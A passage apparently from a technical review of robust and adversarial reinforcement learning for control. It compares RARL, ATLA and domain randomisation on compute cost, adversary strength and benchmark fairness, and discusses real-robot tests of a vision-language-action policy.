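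They tested the approach on a linear model of a Boeing 747's flight. Under pure random noise, the robust controller performed almost as well as the ordinary one. When the average of the noise drifted slowly, as it might in a changing wind, the robust controller did best of the four controllers they compared. It also did best against the worst-case disturbance, although the test adversary had exactly the strength the design assumed.

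### Why an adversary can still improve undisturbed performance

The linear calculation compares two exact solutions. The ordinary controller is the best possible one for the undisturbed system, so no other controller can outperform it there. Training doesn't guarantee an exact solution, so the calculation doesn't contradict the reports by Pinto and colleagues, and by Tessler and colleagues, that agents trained with an adversary often did better even when nothing disturbed them.

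A deep network rarely reaches the best possible policy. Suppose ordinary training on the leaning body stops too early, at a gain of 1.8. From a lean of 1 with no disturbance, the resulting controller has a cost of 2.65, whereas a fully trained one would have a cost of 2.41. The robust controller designed for γ = 2 has a cost of 2.53, so it does better than the undertrained controller even without a disturbance. An adversary can help in this way through wider exploration or regularisation, the two effects that Tessler and colleagues separated.

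Neither effect necessarily requires an adversary. Gu, Shi and colleagues found that PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, performed better on a walking robot when its actions or safety signal contained random noise. They suggest that the right amount of disturbance in training may improve performance generally. If the benefit comes from correcting incomplete training, it should shrink as ordinary training improves, but these experiments don't test that.

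### Computation and tuning

Training an adversary alongside the agent doubles the computation and data required, as Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) note. Domain randomisation avoids this increase. In the RRLS experiments on Walker, TD3 and domain randomisation improved quickly at the start, while RARL settled only near the end of its 5 million steps.

How a benchmark counts the extra data can change the result. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues followed ATLA's original settings and gave its agent about two and a half times as many steps as PPO, which favours the adversarial method. On the humanoid and the drawer, they counted the adversary's data too and kept the totals equal. Half of ATLA's data went to the adversary, so its agent got only half as much training as PPO.

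Steps are also a poor measure of computing time. On a simulated walker, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

The designer must also choose how strong to make the adversary. For linear systems, Lee and colleagues use bisection to find the γ that matches a given limit on the adversary, solving a Riccati equation at each step. With neural networks, every candidate strength needs a new training run. If a method needs twice as much data as ordinary training, trying five strengths takes ten times as much simulation as training one ordinary agent, even with only one seed per strength.

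Chen and colleagues varied RARL's adversary strength and training schedule by task. On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the adversary could push with 5 N, and the two sides took equal turns. In a maze, it could push with 10 N, but the agent had two turns for each of the adversary's, and the adversary applied no force a quarter of the time. For the car race with TRPO, the agent had five turns for each of the adversary's, after a warm-up of 300,000 steps.

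The adversary's 5 N limit was small compared with the disturbances in these tests. HalfCheetah's torso weighs about 62 N, so a 40% change in gravity alters the weight of the torso alone by 25 N, five times the adversary's limit. The shove in the Hopper test was twelve times as strong as any push in RARL's Hopper training. A stronger adversary might have prepared the agents better, or it might have stopped them from learning at all. If the designer chooses the adversary's strength by trying several values on the test environments, the final score no longer measures robustness to unforeseen changes.

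### Evidence from real machines

Chen and colleagues used measurements from a real two-armed robot to judge how severe one of their simulated tests was. The policy was π0.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They had fine-tuned it on demonstrations of inserting a battery into a computer mouse, without robust training, so the test shows what such a policy is sensitive to but not whether a robust method would help.

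At the most severe level, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under changed gravity but only 33% when the images were blurred. The blur altered the images by 13%. A change in brightness altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance, so the size of a pixel change is a poor predictor of its effect on performance.

According to logs from the real robot, the delay between command and movement was 83 milliseconds and the error in its commands was 0.020 radians. Both match the second of the four simulated levels. The delay is also slightly longer than the longest in the humanoid test, in which the two highest-scoring policies usually fell. The robots differ, but delays of that size do occur in practice.

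Physical tests of adversarially trained policies have used weaker baselines than the simulated benchmarks have. Gu, Jia and Choset compared their pendulum agent with an ordinary one, and Zhai and colleagues compared their quadcopter controller with a conventional one. Neither experiment included a policy trained on randomly varied physics, although that method had a higher average return than RARL on all five RRLS tasks.
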